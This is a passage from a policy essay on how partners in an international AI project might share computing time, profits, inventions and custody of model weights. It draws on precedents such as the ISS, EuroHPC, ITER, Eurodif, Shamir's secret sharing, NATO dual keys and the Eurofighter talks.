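The International Space Station partners first set aside the power and crew time needed to run the station. Under NASA and ESA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998), NASA gets 76.6 percent of the rest, Japan 12.8, ESA 8.3 and Canada 2.3. Each partner pays a matching percentage of their common running costs, and can barter or sell its share of the power and crew time.

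ESA keeps only 51 percent of the experiment space in the laboratory it built for the International Space Station. Nearly all the rest goes to NASA, mostly because NASA supplies the station's services and manages the programme. In an AI project, a country that supplied the chips could similarly claim almost half the computing time in a partner's data centre.

If the partners in the International Space Station cannot agree on how to run it, the American chair of their coordination board can decide most technical matters. But the board cannot change any partner's rights under the memorandum, so a partner overruled on the schedule still keeps its share.

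On the International Space Station, Russia keeps all the resources its own segment provides, apart from some agreed exchanges, and has its own control centre in Moscow. This arrangement suits rivals because it leaves them less to divide. The United States and China could likewise run separate computing clusters under one treaty, though they would lose much of the benefit of pooling their chips.

EuroHPC buys supercomputers with EU and national money. A 2021 EU regulation gives the EU computing time on each machine in proportion to what it pays, up to 50 percent on the largest machines and 35 percent on mid-sized ones. The host country, or the group of countries backing the machine, gets the rest. Reviewers normally award the EU's share to proposals on merit. EuroHPC's board monitors how much time each country's users get and can propose training for users who lack the skills to compete.

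*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, a 2026 amendment, extends this to AI gigafactories, which are large data centres for training and running very large models. The EU pays for up to 17 percent of the computing equipment, participating states at least match that, and both get computing time in proportion to what they pay. If the EU and the states each pay 17 percent, the private consortium that pays for the rest would presumably control about two thirds of the time.

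Canada joined the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking on 30 October 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026). Canadian researchers and companies will be able to apply for time on JUPITER, a powerful supercomputer in Germany (McLauchlan, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, 2026). This right to apply is weaker than a fixed share of the machine. But Canada is also building a public supercomputer and is open to linking it to the network, which would give Canada something to trade.

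The two Gemini telescopes, in Hawaii and Chile, also began with shares based on payment. The United States paid 48 percent, Britain 24, Canada 14 and four other countries the rest, and each received observing time in proportion, according to Astro-Canada's *The Gemini North and South Observatory*. For the second half of 2024, the Gemini Observatory estimated that Chile would receive 152 of about 1,450 hours as a host, more than Korea or Brazil.

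Gemini Observatory's *Participant Subscription* explains that the observatory calculates each semester which members have used too much or too little telescope time, and the members take this into account later. This works well in astronomy because most objects can still be observed a year later. But an hour of processor time owed from last year is worth much less if a competitor has trained a better model in the meantime.

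The Institut Laue-Langevin (ILL), a neutron source in Grenoble, allocates beam time mainly on merit. Expert panels judge the proposals, and managers then adjust the results for national balance, which typically affects 5–10 percent of the beam time, according to ILL's *Standard beamtime access*. At least two thirds of the people submitting a proposal must normally work in member countries. Canada's beam time will depend on how much it invests, according to Neutrons Canada's *Institut Laue-Langevin*, and the ILL is already treating Canadians like members while it waits for the investment.

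CERN relies on merit even more. Committees of scientists assess proposed experiments, and no member state owns a fixed share of the beam. This is easier for CERN because everyone in a large experiment can use its data. A Portuguese physicist and a German one can study the same collision, so neither country loses much when the other's proposal is chosen.

### Dividing 100 million hours

Suppose X, Y and Z pay 50, 30 and 20 percent of the cost of 100 million processor-hours, the amount EFAI's members plan to provide each year. They could divide the hours in proportion to payment. They could let independent reviewers choose the best proposals, which in this example favours X because it has the largest AI laboratories. Or they could guarantee each member half of the share it paid for and let the reviewers award the other 50 million hours in the same proportions as they would have awarded all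 100 million.

| Million hours | X | Y | Z | X's lead over Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By payment | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| By merit | 65 | 25 | 10 | 55 |
| Floor plus merit | 57.5 | 27.5 | 15 | 42.5 |

When merit alone decides, X gains relative to both partners and Z gets half of what it paid for. With the floor, Z gets three quarters. The floor would have to cover 60 percent of each member's share for Z to get 80 percent, the lowest minimum that ESA's members can set for contracts. Merit could equally favour a small country with excellent universities, and then the largest payer would complain.

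Choosing on merit should also produce better research. If it makes each hour a fifth more productive, Y's 25 million hours produce as much as 30 million would have, so Y loses nothing. Z's 10 million produce as much as 12 million, so Z still loses. But if the members share all their results, Z can use the whole pool's output, which is now a fifth larger, and has good reason to prefer merit as well. EuroHPC combines merit-based selection with shared results by requiring most users of the EU's share to follow open-science rules. Z would still miss out on the experience of running the experiments.

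The comparison also depends on how much computing time the members have at home. Suppose X's own chips provide 400 million hours a year and Z's only 10 million. When they divide the pool by payment, Z's total triples to 30 million while X's rises by an eighth to 450 million. Z is catching up if states compare percentages, as Mosher argued, but if Z worries about the largest model X could train, it is falling further behind, because the gap has grown from 390 to 420 million hours.

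What a member does with its unused time could reveal its motives. If Z can use only 12 million of its 20 million hours and wants only money for the rest, it will sell the other 8 million to the highest bidder, probably X. If it fears X, it might sell them to Y for less or leave them unused.

### Who gets cut in a shortage

A rule that seems fair when computing hours are plentiful can become very unfair in a shortage. Suppose a power failure leaves the pool with 60 million hours instead of 100 million. If every member takes the same percentage cut, X gets 30 million, Y 18 million and Z 12 million. If X hosts the machines and takes its full 50 million first, Y is left with 6 million and Z with 4 million. X's lead over Z then grows from 30 million hours before the failure to 46 million.

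Under EuroHPC's emergency rule, the director must grant direct access when the EU requests it for health, climate and other emergencies, or for cases the EU considers essential to its security and defence. Members can accept this because they have a say in what the EU requests. In a project led by the United States, "essential to security" could come to cover most of what Washington wanted to run. The partners would want the treaty to limit how long such priority lasts and to require the United States to return the computing hours soon afterwards.

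Member states could also follow the example of the International Space Station and set aside computing time for common needs before dividing the rest. Safety tests and protection against theft would then use shared time, so no member could gain hours for itself by skimping on them.

### What Iran got from Eurodif

All these shares depend on the host delivering them, and Eurodif shows what can happen when it doesn't. France and several partners founded this joint venture in 1973 to enrich uranium for power stations. The partners would help pay for a plant in France and buy its product, while only France had access to the technology. This limited the spread of enrichment know-how, but Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* points out that it also left the partners without information they needed to judge the plant's investments. The plant operated under French law alone, whereas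 Urenco had an agreement among three governments.

Iran soon took over Sweden's place in the venture. In 1974 the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion for the plant. The loan was to entitle Iran to buy 10 percent of the enriched uranium. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment. It also owned 40 percent of Sofidif, a company that owned 25 percent of Eurodif, according to a report quoted in FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. That gave Iran an indirect stake of 10 percent in Eurodif.

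The plant started work in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. Iran's new government had little interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. Iran then demanded its loan back with interest, while France demanded compensation for the cancelled orders. *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021) covers the dispute in French courts over whether creditors could freeze the loan repayments. According to MEES's *Financial and Banking News* (1987), Iran's parliament approved a deal in May 1987 under which France would repay $330 million and the two sides would go to arbitration.

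They settled at the end of 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion in total. American prices had risen about 2.8-fold since 1974, so this was worth only around 60 percent as much as the original loan.

By then Iran wanted the uranium after all. France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990, and Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran. Iran was still an indirect shareholder, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. By then France was also blocking Iran's dividends under UN sanctions. Sofidif still existed at the end of 2025, and the French nuclear company Orano held 60 percent of it, according to Orano's *Annual Activity Report 2025*.

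Iran cancelled first, so France did not simply cheat a loyal partner. Iran had no working nuclear power station until 2011, so it probably lost little electricity, but it did lose the chance to change its mind. It has since cited Eurodif as proof that it cannot rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich uranium at home, though it had other reasons to want its own enrichment plants.

More recently, a French company has been in Iran's position. Orano was the operator and majority shareholder of SOMAÏR, a uranium mining company in Niger, but in December 2024 it confirmed that it had lost operational control (Orano 2024). A year later it condemned a shipment of SOMAÏR's uranium as illegal (Orano 2025). Orano had a right to buy the uranium, and a tribunal had ordered Niger not to transfer it, but neither gave the company much protection against the government that controlled the site.

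A right like Iran's is worth least if the host is likely to refuse when its partner most needs the product. Suppose a member's right to run a joint AI model is worth 2 to it in an ordinary year and 20 in a crisis year, and one year in ten is a crisis year. If the host always delivers, the right is worth an average of 3.8 a year. If the host delivers in every ordinary year but never in a crisis, the average falls by more than half, to 1.8, even though the host has kept its word in nine years out of ten.

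A refund doesn't help a government whose hospitals or cyber defences couldn't use the model during a crisis. Nervous members will therefore want guarantees they can enforce themselves, for example by holding the model weights.

### Rights to use and adapt the model

The weakest useful access right lets a member send questions to a model on the project's servers. A stronger one lets the member train the model further on its own data, so that the model can handle Polish tax law, for example, or run a Dutch port. This adaptation helps smaller members whose languages and industries the main developers might neglect. It also helps members with good engineers and large datasets more than others, and it can remove a model's safeguards.

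The project could let members adapt the model on its own servers and test the result before anyone uses it. Health ministries might accept that arrangement if the project protected patients' records. Intelligence services probably would not, because they would have to put their secret data on machines that a partner might control.

The draft treaty published by Forethought gives members no better access to the project's models than non-members that follow its rules, which MacAskill calls countries "in good standing". Both can buy access to the models the project chooses to open. Members also get a share of the profits, influence over decisions and the right to buy advanced chips, but the draft does not guarantee them free use of the best model, any right to adapt it or a reserved place in the queue. Germany, for example, could pay billions towards a model and then have to rent it on the same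 terms as a country that had paid nothing.

### Military use

EuroHPC's machines are mainly for civilian work, with an exception for security and defence. On the space station, the partner that provides a module decides whether a planned use of it is peaceful. Under a similar rule, each host in an AI project would decide whether members' uses of its data centres were peaceful. If MacAskill's plan used this rule, the United States would make that decision for half the computing power, and a member without a data centre would have no say.

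Members could also gain militarily from the shared computers even if military work were banned on them. X could move 50 million hours of medical research from its own computers to the pool, which would free those hours at home for its armed forces. Z has few computers of its own, so it could free very little.

A ban on military use of the model itself would have more effect if the joint model were much better than anything the members had at home. The project could check how members used the model on its own servers, but armed forces would be very reluctant to let partners read their queries. Once members had their own copies, the project could no longer see how they used them.

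Members might find it easier to agree on defensive work whose results they can share. If the model finds and fixes a flaw in widely used software, every member benefits from the repair. But a member that learned of the flaw early could use it to attack others that had not yet installed the repair, so all members would need to be told at the same time.

### Inventions brought in and inventions made inside

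ITER distinguishes between "background" intellectual property, which a member already had or developed separately, and "generated" intellectual property, which the project produces. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes the basic principle as sharing generated intellectual property as widely as is appropriate.

The ITER agreement gives the organisation ownership of inventions made by its staff, including seconded staff. All members get a free, permanent licence to use these inventions for fusion research. They can also get commercial licences on equal terms, though they may have to pay. Licences already granted continue if a member leaves.

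The agreement gives much stronger protection to what members bring in. The owner keeps it, but if the reactor depends on it, the owner must normally license it free of charge to the other members for publicly funded fusion research. Trade secrets are an exception. The organisation can use them to build, run and repair the reactor, but the other members get only a promise that the owner will use its "best efforts" to sell them a licence or the finished part.

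In an AI project, that exception could cover most of the important knowledge. An American company would bring its training methods, its data and years of unpublished experimental results, most of them trade secrets. Under ITER's rules, it could use these to build the joint model without sharing them with its partners. The members would also have to decide who owns a model that the project develops from one the company had already trained. If they treated the new model as background property, the company could own much of what the members had paid for.

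Sharing the inventions made inside the project would do more to limit how much the gap grows. Suppose X uses some of its hours to discover how to train a model with 20 percent less computing. Its 50 million hours can then do the work of 62.5 million. If X keeps the method secret, its lead over Z grows from the equivalent of 30 million hours to 42.5 million. If X shares the method, it can still do the same amount of work, but Z's 20 million hours do the work of 25 million, so X's lead grows only to 37.5 million.

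However, a strict duty to share might drive the best research out of the project. A member could make a discovery on its own computers and call it background property, or tell its scientists to save their best ideas until they came home. ITER keeps a database in which members declare what they brought in and what they have since invented. An AI project could do the same and ask for the first declarations before work began, but members would have trouble describing a trade secret precisely enough to prove who had it first without giving it away.

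AI agents complicate ownership further. If agents invent something while working for the project, it makes sense for the project to own the result, as it would with staff. But if a member state uses its own share of computing time to have an agent design a new chip, it will expect to own the design. The member with the most computing time will then probably own the most inventions. The members could at least agree to share any invention that speeds up AI research, regardless of whose computing time produced it.

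### Revenue and equity for countries outside

Each space station partner keeps what it earns from selling its time. ITER puts its royalties into its own budget. EuroHPC charges market prices for commercial work, limits it to 20 percent of the EU's time and uses the fees to cover its operating costs. In MacAskill's plan, members would receive profits in proportion to their investment.

Dividing the profits fairly may still leave most of the benefit undivided. If the project sells access to the model at cost, it makes no profit, and the gains go to the companies that use the model most, many of them probably American. Prices are not on MacAskill's list of major decisions, so the United States could set them with its own votes. A partner with a small software industry should care at least as much about the price of access as about its share of the profits.

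Countries in good standing would also receive profits through the 10 percent of equity reserved for them. MacAskill would divide half of this equity equally among these countries and half according to population. He hopes this will give countries outside the project a reason not to steal its model or race against it.

If 180 countries with nearly all the world's people qualified and the project made a profit of $100 billion in a year, Iceland would get about $28 million (some $70 per person), India about $920 million (63 cents per person) and the United States $52 billion (about $150 per person). China would get slightly less than India if it stayed outside the project as a country in good standing, which is hardly enough to make it give up frontier AI. MacAskill expects profits to be far larger if the project builds AGI, and he would also offer access to AI products and a promise not to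 use AI against any country's sovereignty. But a government afraid of the United States would doubt that promise, and its share of the profits would not give it the means to defend itself if the United States broke the promise.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) warn in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that this kind of sharing can amount to dependence, and that few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems. Members would also vote on which countries were in good standing. A country that lost that vote would be in much the same position as Iran in 2007, which still owned its shares but could not collect the dividends.

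## Who holds the model weights

Iran owned a tenth of Eurodif but never held any of its uranium. Members of an AI project could protect themselves better, because the weights are a file that they can copy or encrypt. The project can leave the weights with one host or give every member a full copy. It can also encrypt them and split the key among members, so that several must agree before anyone can use the model.

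| Arrangement | Can a member lose access? | Can its partners restrain it? |
|---|---|---|
| One host keeps the weights | Yes, unless it is the host | Only the host can restrain others, and nobody can restrain the host |
| Every member has a full copy | No | No |
| Members split the key | Yes, if enough partners object | Yes, if enough partners object |

### One host, or a copy for everyone

Keeping the weights with a single host is the simplest choice and leaves thieves only one site to attack, but it also lets the host cut off the other members. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency on 2 June 2026. Ten days later an American order ended their access, and neither held anything it could keep using. Members of a joint project would also have votes and a treaty, but they would be just as unable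 to use the model on the first day of a dispute.

Belfield suggests that a project could pass weights securely to a licensed body in each member country, and compares this with the bank of nuclear material that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953. If Poland ran a copy on its own machines in Warsaw, for example, no foreign official could switch the model off, but the other members also couldn't stop Poland from using it for cyberattacks or removing its safeguards.

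Full copies also raise the risk of theft. If each site has a 5 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, nine independent sites have about a 37 percent chance of at least one theft. A laboratory that publishes its weights, as EFAI might, gives everyone a copy.

A member state will want its own copy of the weights if it fears being cut off, and limits on partners' access if it fears what they might do with the model. The same government may well have both fears, about different partners.

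### Splitting a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir, a cryptographer, used points on a curve instead of locks.

Suppose the key is the number 5, and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The project picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. It counts modulo 11, which means that the numbers start again at 0 after 10, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. Each member receives one point:

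- f(1) = 5 + 3 = 8
- f(2) = 5 + 6 = 11, which becomes 0
- f(3) = 5 + 9 = 14, which becomes 3

If the first two members combine their points, they see the line fall from 8 to 0. Modulo 11, a fall of 8 is the same as a rise of 3, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from 8 gives f(0) = 5, which is the key. The first and third members see a fall of 5 over two steps, which is the same as a rise of 6, so they also find a slope of 3 and a key of 5. The second and third can do the same.

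On its own, the first member knows only that the line passes through 8 at x = 1. A key of 0 would mean a slope of 8, a key of 1 a slope of 7, and so on. Each of the eleven possible keys fits exactly one slope, and the project chose the slope at random, so all eleven keys remain equally likely.

Real keys are numbers with dozens of digits, so the project would replace 11 with a much larger prime number. To require six members instead of two, it would use a curve with powers of x up to the fifth. The project needs to split only the key this way. Every member's data centre can hold the encrypted weights, because the file is useless without the key.

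### Six to unlock, four to block

MacAskill's plan, published with Forethought, would split the key to the model weights among the nine founders "if technically feasible". Unlocking the weights would take two thirds of the founders, or six, so any four could prevent it by withholding their parts. Five founders who pooled their parts would know no more about the key than one founder does alone.

The United States has 52 percent of the votes in this plan, but the unlocking rule counts founders, not votes, so it has no more say over the key than New Zealand. Its eight partners could unlock the model without it, and it would surely object. Shamir's method allows a compromise in which some members hold more parts of the key than others. Suppose the United States held four parts, each partner held one, and unlocking took nine of the twelve. The United States would have a veto, because its partners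 would hold only eight parts. It would still need five partners to unlock the model, and any four could block it. This matches the rule for major decisions, but no one would need to count votes.

Splitting the key this way also gives the project some protection against accidents. With equal parts and a threshold of six, the founders can lose three parts and still recover the key. If they lose four, they also lose the model unless they have a backup. When a member leaves, the others can draw a new curve for the same key, and the departing member's old part will not combine with the new ones. But old parts still combine with one another, so the remaining members have to destroy theirs.

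### Access against restraint

If nine founders hold equal parts, the number needed to unlock the model and the number needed to block it always add up to ten. Requiring one more founder to unlock the model therefore makes misuse harder, but it also means that one fewer founder is needed to block use.

How much this matters depends on whether partners can tell legitimate requests from dangerous ones. Suppose one founder wants to unlock the model, and each of the other eight independently approves 80 percent of legitimate requests but only 20 percent of dangerous ones.

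| Founders needed to unlock | Founders able to block | Legitimate requests that succeed | Dangerous requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 99% | 6% |
| 6 | 4 | 94% | 1% |
| 9 | 1 | 17% | under 0.01% |

By these figures, two thirds is a sensible threshold. Requiring everyone to agree would make the model almost unusable, and requiring only three to agree would let through half of the dangerous requests.

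Real partners would judge less independently than this, because the United States could pressure several allies at once in a crisis. If each partner approved a legitimate request only half the time, 36 percent of such requests would succeed instead of 94 percent. Partners may also disagree in good faith about what is legitimate. If Germany wanted to use the model to break into the servers behind an attack on its power grid, it might consider this defence while other partners considered it an attack.

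### What happens after the model is unlocked

An encrypted model can't run until someone decrypts it on machines in some country. From then on, who controls those machines matters more than who holds the key. In one of Shamir's examples, a device rebuilds a company's signing key from its executives' cards, signs a cheque and destroys the key. That takes a moment, whereas a model that serves hospitals has to stay decrypted continuously.

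The founders could approve the model's use for a limited period, after which running it on the machines would require new approval. If approval lasted one day, four worried founders could stop a misused model within a day, but they could cut off a partner's hospitals just as fast. If it lasted a year, the hospitals' access would be much more secure, but a threatened member might have to wait months for the model to be stopped. The founders would therefore still have to weigh access against restraint when deciding how long approvals should last.

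Splitting the key gives the founders no control over copies already made of the unlocked weights. They cannot recall those copies or disable them by changing the key.

Retraining the model, whether to adapt it to Polish tax law or to teach it to find software flaws, produces new weights that the old key does not protect. The project would have to make sure that every training run ends with encrypted weights and new key parts for all the founders. For a government worried about a compounding lead, this matters more than custody of the current model, because a partner that controls the newer weights can pull ahead even if control of the old ones is shared.

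### Machines that keep secrets from their owners

Secure hardware could reduce the power of whoever owns the machines. Nvidia's recent AI chips can already run programs in an "enclave", a sealed part of the system meant to hide data and weights even from the machine's owner, usually with little loss of speed. The 2025 report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a developer could encrypt weights so that only particular chips could decrypt them.

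A more ambitious design adds a second processor to each AI chip and puts both in a tamper-proof case. The second processor checks what the chip is doing and can enforce rules on it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains how states could share a model on such chips. The receiving state could use the model in complete privacy, and the sender could not take it back. But the receiver could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards.

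This would considerably ease the conflict between access and restraint, because members could agree on the restraints first and then give everyone lasting access. But they would have to get the restraints right, because they could not withdraw the model if it later turned out to be able to do something dangerous that nobody had thought to forbid.

These chips are still a proposal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says that several technical problems remain and that early versions may have to compromise on security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) reports what leaders in industry, government and civil society thought most needed doing. Confidential computing (the use of enclaves to protect weights) ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights ranked eighth. Some of the paper's contributors work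 for companies that sell AI security, so they have a reason to stress what is missing, but these tasks would probably not have ranked so highly if ready-made products were adequate.

Trials so far have been small. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and the start-up Mithril Security built a demonstration in which a borrower runs a model on its own machines without direct access to the weights. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, Britain's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. They put GPT-2, a 2019 model that was already public, and a set of biology data into an enclave, where the company and the institute could each approve or refuse every computation. The test took less than two hours to run and showed that a company and a government can share control over a computation.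 Running a secret frontier model for nine governments would be far harder, especially as a host government has physical access and plenty of time, and enclave makers generally do not promise protection against an owner with both.

Uranium enrichment is a somewhat encouraging precedent. Orano runs Urenco's centrifuges in a French plant as "black boxes", using them without learning how they work, even though it owns half of the company that makes them. But governments monitor this arrangement, and Orano would gain little by breaking it.

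Fully homomorphic encryption would avoid the need to trust the machine, because it lets a computer run a model without ever decrypting the weights. But it typically takes thousands of times as much computation as running the model unencrypted, or more. Even at a thousand times, the 100 million chip-hours a year that EFAI's members plan to provide would do the work of about eleven ordinary chips running all year. That rules it out for running a frontier model, though it may be useful for small checks.

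A cruder method is to divide the model. One country holds most of its layers and another holds the rest, so both must help compute every answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an internationally monitored data centre could compute a small but crucial part of the model, perhaps a single layer. Splitting the model avoids the huge overhead of encrypted computing, but it slows the model down, and a power cut or a quarrel in either country stops the service in both.

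### Shutdown switches and machines in several countries

MacAskill does not say whether the leader of any one of the nine founders could use the shutdown switches to stop everything. If so, one government could override the two-thirds rule by shutting down a model that six had agreed to unlock. If each founder had a 2 percent chance of using its switch in a given year, by mistake or to make a point, the chance of at least one shutdown that year would be about 17 percent. A better rule would let one founder order a pause of a few days and require four to extend it.

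A host that has decided to break the treaty could keep an off switch from working, because it controls the building the machines are in. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions operating licences as an alternative, which would let each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI computing power. If the chips stopped whenever a licence ran out, a host could not keep them running by ignoring a shutdown signal. The licences would mostly serve as leverage. A lagging state could threaten to stop its rivals' chips unless they slowed down or shared their technology, and it might never have to carry out the threat. It would also have to accept that its rivals could stop the chips its own hospitals and banks use.

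Spreading the data centres over several countries is less elegant than a switch, but it would probably protect the partners more reliably, and it does not depend on technology that has yet to be invented. If the United States seized its half of the computers in MacAskill's plan, its partners would still have the other half, encrypted copies of the weights and eight parts of the key, two more than they need. The United States could go on using any model already unlocked on its machines, but it would not be the only country with one.

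The partners would have to build a great deal first. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that Europe has about a tenth as much working AI compute as the United States. They also note that nobody has yet shown that the newest methods for training one model across distant sites work at the scale of the largest frontier models. Without such methods, the partners might be able to run the last shared model but not train its successor.

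The draft treaty attached to MacAskill's plan leaves out the split key and the switches. It puts half the computers outside the United States, but would allow that entire half to be in one country. A nervous partner should insist that the treaty itself include all three safeguards.

### NATO's dual keys

NATO countries have shared control of dangerous technology since the late 1950s. Between 1959 and 1963 Britain had 60 American-made Thor missiles. A British officer's key launched each missile and an American officer's key armed its warhead, so neither government could use the weapon alone.

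The United States had looser control over its nuclear bombs in Europe. Members of Congress who toured bases there in 1960 found allied aircraft on alert, loaded with American bombs. The United States formally had custody of the bombs, but an allied pilot sat in the cockpit and a lone American sentry stood guard. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe.

The United States still stores nuclear bombs in several allied countries and keeps the codes. Germany provides aircraft and pilots to deliver some of the bombs. It can refuse to fly, but it cannot use a bomb without American consent or stop the United States from using its many other nuclear weapons. The dual key therefore gives Germany a veto over its own part in an attack, but no guarantee that it could use the weapons if it needed them. France wanted that guarantee and built its own nuclear weapons.

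In the early 1960s the United States offered its allies a jointly owned fleet with mixed crews and 200 nuclear missiles. It intended to keep a veto over firing, so the allies would have shared the cost and the crewing but still depended on an American decision to use the missiles. West Germany was keen, but France and others were not, and the plan failed within a few years.

Dual-key control suits nuclear bombs better than AI models. A bomb can deter an enemy for decades while locked, but a model is useful only while it runs. People with access to a model could also copy it, which pilots cannot do with a bomb.

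### Promises, escrow and mutual dependence

When American cruise missiles arrived in Britain in 1983, Margaret Thatcher's government could have had a dual key by buying the missiles, but it declined because of the price. It relied instead on an understanding from the early 1950s that any use of the bases would be a joint decision. Such an understanding may be enough for a close ally. A member of an AI project could similarly save money by accepting a legal guarantee of access instead of paying for its own data centres.

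Such a guarantee has to be detailed, because a host could honour a promise of "access" and still give its partner an older version, a slower queue or a month's delay. Partners would want the same version on the same day, reserved computing capacity and continued service while a court or tribunal hears any dispute. Within the EU, one state can take another to the Court of Justice, but the treaties leave national security to each member state. A government that cut off a partner would very likely cite national security, as Washington did in June.

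Another substitute is escrow, in which a trusted third party keeps a copy and releases it if the host stops delivering. Companies often do this with software in case a supplier goes bankrupt. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that cannot buy fuel elsewhere. However, a stored frontier model loses its value much faster than stored uranium. If the project deposits new weights every three months, a member that is cut off may get a copy almost three months old, about as far behind the frontier as the best open Chinese model is now. The member would also need its own chips to run the copy, and an escrow agent willing to release it over the host's objections.

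Members might instead rely on mutual dependence. A commentary from the Brussels university VUB points to the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Belgian research centre Imec. It calls these useful levers but "far from sufficient". The newsletter Silicon Continent argues that big customers are harder to cut off, and cites Nvidia's lobbying for permission to sell chips to China.

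The June order exposed a weakness in that argument. Europe was already a large market, but the American government made the decision and Anthropic lost the sales. A host can also withdraw a model in an afternoon, while a ban on new chipmaking machines might take years to hurt, although stopping spare parts and repairs would work faster. European countries would also have to agree to use their leverage. Brookings gives reason to doubt they would, since EU members could not agree at first on joining Pax Silica.

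Mutual dependence is more convincing inside a project, where members can design the system so that if one side loses the service, the other loses it at the same time. Two countries that each held half of a model's layers would be reluctant to start a dispute, because neither could run the model alone.

### A French model with German money

Europeans could face the same problem among themselves. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *AI nationalism, Europe included* (2026) that if the French company Mistral became Europe's answer to OpenAI, other Europeans would depend heavily on France, which might seem fine today but would be "much less fun for the Germans" later. A suggestion that circulated on the news site Digg the same month would address this worry by having Germany help pay for a French-led effort in return for joint custody of the model and legal guarantees of access.

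With only France and Germany holding keys, "joint custody" could mean either that each government can unlock the model alone or that both must agree. In the first case, each in effect has a full copy. In the second, France can still cut Germany off, but only by losing the model itself. A third key holder, such as the Netherlands, would allow a two-out-of-three rule like the one in the numerical example. Germany could then get around a French refusal if the Netherlands agreed, but France and the Netherlands could also unlock the model without Germany.

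Germany has much more reason to fear losing access to the model than to fear what France would do with it, so a full copy on German machines would suit Germany best. France would probably object because German companies could use the copy to compete with Mistral. A licence could limit the copy to public services and emergencies. If Germany only wanted a better price, it might accept cheap access to French servers instead.

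Custody would still leave both governments dependent on the company, because holding the weights would not give them the Mistral engineers' knowledge of how to build the next model. Cowen expects France to end up with one such champion at most, which would give that company considerable influence over French politics. The two countries also have a poor record on joint technology projects. Silicon Continent describes Quaero, a Franco-German search engine launched in 2005 to compete with Google. After disagreements, the Germans left to build their own, called Theseus, and both projects had ended by 2013. Germany would therefore need a right to each new version as well as the first, and it would be wise to pay in instalments as the copies arrive.

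## Two European fighter projects that split: 1985 and 2026

In June 2026, France and Germany dropped the fighter aircraft at the centre of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a joint programme with an estimated cost of up to €100 billion. France had left an earlier European fighter project in 1985 over several of the same issues.

None of the partners expected to fight one another, so any fear of relative gains was that a partner's aircraft industry might learn enough from the joint work to dominate the business for decades. Countries develop a new fighter about once in a generation, so a company that misses one may lose the ability to design the next.

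### The talks of 1983–85

In the early 1980s the air forces of Britain, France, Italy, Spain and West Germany wanted a new fighter for the mid-1990s. Ritchie (2025) wrote *Eurofighter Typhoon*, a history of their talks, for the historical branch of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF). He draws mainly on British records, so his account is more reliable on what the British wanted than on French motives.

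Michael Heseltine, who became British defence secretary in January 1983, argued that a national fighter would cost 15–20 percent more than a shared one. He thought the five countries might buy 800–1,000 aircraft between them. West Germany insisted on including France, which liked the idea of lower costs and access to its partners' technology, especially Rolls-Royce engines.

That July the head of British defence sales warned that he expected France to demand leadership of the design and an engine based on the M88, a project of the French company SNECMA. He pointed out that Britain and France had built the Jaguar attack aircraft together only under French design leadership, and that France had withdrawn from the British-led Tornado.

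Much of the argument was about weight. France first wanted an aircraft of about 8.5 tonnes empty, while Heseltine's military advisers wanted about 10.5. In July 1984 the five defence ministers agreed on 9.5. According to GlobalSecurity's *Rafale*, France preferred a lighter aircraft because it would cost less, sell better abroad and suit the French navy's carriers. IRSEM's *27 mars 1994 : vol inaugural de l’Eurofighter 2000 Typhoon* (2025), from the French defence ministry's research institute, adds that France wanted M88 engines. The RAF feared that such an aircraft would not be agile enough to beat the next Soviet fighters.

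Dassault, the French company that had sold about 1,500 Mirage fighters abroad, was already developing its own aircraft. It refused to discuss technical matters with the other companies, and in March 1985 a senior French official declined to order it to do so. In June France asked for a design office in Paris and a French technical director. The British ambassador in Paris had warned that France was in less of a hurry than its partners, because every delay let Dassault sell more Mirages and get further with its new design.

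By then the technical gap had become fairly small. In November 1984 France wanted engines with 80–82 kilonewtons of thrust, while the other four wanted 90. In late July 1985 France offered 86 or 87, and Germany proposed a compromise of 89–90.

Accounts differ on how much of the work France demanded. EurAsian Times' *France Is An Unreliable Partner?* puts the figure at 46 percent, leaving 54 percent for the other four countries. According to Ritchie's history, Britain was willing to give France about 25 percent, the same as itself and West Germany. The French defence minister had appeared to accept 24.5 percent, but in July a French official reopened the question. France may well have wanted more than a quarter, but the evidence for 46 percent is weak.

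On 1 August 1985, officials from the five countries met in Turin and argued into the early hours. Britain, West Germany and Italy then signed without France. They chose a 9.75-tonne aircraft with 90-kilonewton engines, and gave Britain and West Germany 38 percent of the work each and Italy 24 percent. They also agreed to keep places open for France and Spain.

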